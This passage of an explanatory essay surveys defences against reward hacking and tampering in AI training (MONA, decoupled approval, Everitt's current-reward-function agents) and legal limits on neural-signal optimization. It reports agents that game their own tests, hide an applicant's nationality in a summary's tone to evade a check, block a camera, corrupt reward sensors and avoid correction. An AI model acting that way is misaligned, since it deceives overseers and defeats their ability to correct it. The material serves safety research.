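MONA adds the immediate reward for a step to an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds the rewards from all later steps. With MONA, an agent gains nothing from a step that sets up a later trick unless the overseer approves of that step itself.

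They tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model first wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a proper set.
- **Judging loans.** A model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
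- **Pushing boxes.** A simple agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in both boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

A chatbot trained on neural signals could use a similar two-step trick by frightening the user in one message and relieving them in the next. MONA would give the first message no credit for the relief. But it would not stop the chatbot from using a cliffhanger or flattery to make a single answer score well immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy. An agent trained with MONA also still has a reason to manipulate the overseer into approving its current step.

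The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar's team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

The MONA paper also argues against basing approval on hindsight. In the loan task, when approval depended on the decision that a fixed model made from the agent's summary, the agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the fixed model detected it. Rewarding outcomes can therefore reinforce a plan that nobody would have approved. Hindsight is better suited to preventing misleading advice when the result can be checked, and MONA is better suited to agents that take many steps. Developers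 could still use past outcomes to teach overseers what tends to help, as long as the reward for a step does not depend on that step's later effects.

### Can reflection check a momentary signal?

Donoso keeps the raters' score in his formula, so a considered judgement can outweigh a momentary thrill. But the system can influence that judgement too. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study bought the wrong televisions after asking questions and considering the answers. Their decisions were sensible given the false information they had, and more time to think would not have revealed the missing feature.

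Reflection therefore needs information that the system does not control. A reviewer who never talked to the chatbot could provide a check, although they may not know what matters to the user. The user could also set limits beforehand, as the German patient did when he and his doctors agreed on 3 volts. This protects against later temptation, but it can bind people who have good reasons to change their minds.

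Waiting before asking users for their judgement helps only if the influence wears off. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that raises its satisfaction ratings by gradually giving its user preferences that are easier to satisfy. A year later, that user might sincerely approve of the result. Before the change, the same user would have disapproved, and no measurement can settle which judgement should count.

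Putting the reflective judgement into the reward also rewards the model for defeating it. Suppose one answer in a thousand triggers the signal, and one in twenty of those also wins over the reviewer. Just one answer in 20,000 passes both tests, but the advantage such answers need to make up half of all answers rises only from 6.9 to 9.9. The reviewer is more useful for auditing a random sample of answers, with the verdicts kept out of the reward.

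### Removing the incentive to tamper

Better judgement doesn't help if an agent can alter the judgement before it reaches the learning algorithm. In ordinary training, an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback can raise its own rating. Uesato and colleagues propose preventing this with decoupled approval. The agent picks two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other. It learns only from that approval feedback.

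Suppose an agent helps its user half the time and presses on the headset the other half. True approval is 1 for helping and 0 for pressing, but pressing adds 10 to whatever reading arrives next. In ordinary training, pressing scores 10 and helping scores 1. With decoupling, the agent presses during half of the questions about helping and half of the questions about pressing, which adds 5 to the average score for each. Helping then scores higher, averaging 6 compared with 5 for pressing.

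In general, let *k* be the action asked about, δ(*k*) its true approval and *c* the distortion caused by the action taken. The learning algorithm moves the policy in the direction ∇log π(*k*), which makes *k* more likely, in proportion to the reading. Because the two actions are independent, the average update splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

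The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The distortion disappears from the average update, whatever its size.

In the world with the apples and blocks, the results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
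| Approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was a far better overseer than a person would be. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and people could not give feedback on that scale.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that tampering raises the reading equally for every question. A loose sensor might do that, but a drug might not, since someone addicted to it may respond especially strongly to questions about getting more. Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption fails in many real settings. Decoupling also requires people to judge actions that nobody has carried out, which is easier with a rating than with a brain response, because a scanner would record a reaction to the description of an action, not to its effects.

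Another remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, which removes its reason to rewrite the decoder. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour, so it has a reason to prevent changes, including corrections. In their example, an agent whose reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds avoids the user who would correct it. In the second, the agent plans as if its current reward function would always guide it. It has no reason to seek or avoid the correction, so it runs into the user, is corrected, and collects diamonds.

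For neural reward, the second version is safer because developers may well discover that a decoder rewards fear and want to replace it. That version's guarantee assumes that the reward function does not affect the world and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

Neither version stops an agent from feeding the decoder a recording of a delighted person's brain activity. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the sensor. The agent then gains nothing from a recording it believes is fake, but this works only if developers can read those beliefs reliably. None of these designs fixes a reward that was wrong from the start, so an agent rewarded for its user's euphoria could still increase its reward by drugging them.

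### What the law restricts

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to limiting the optimization itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to Recital 29, which helps interpret the ban, machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier because they allow more control over the stimuli people receive. Under the same recital, the provider need not have intended the harm, so the ban can cover a technique that emerges from training without anyone planning it.

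The Act does not forbid optimizing against a neural signal as such, and it exempts most research and development before a system reaches the market. A chatbot that was only somewhat more engaging would probably not meet the test of significant harm. The Act also bans most AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work. Its recitals list satisfaction as an emotion, so the ban could restrict decoders used on employed raters.

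UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require informed consent, and regulate products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction. It therefore covers the use of neural signals as well as their collection, but it is not legally binding.

American neural-data laws mostly govern data handling. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws. Colorado requires consent to process it, though its definition covers only data used to identify people. California lets people limit how companies use it. Neither law has rules on what a company may train a system to maximize with lawfully obtained data. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so a company that trained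 a chatbot on brain responses predicted from text alone would probably not be using neural data about its users.
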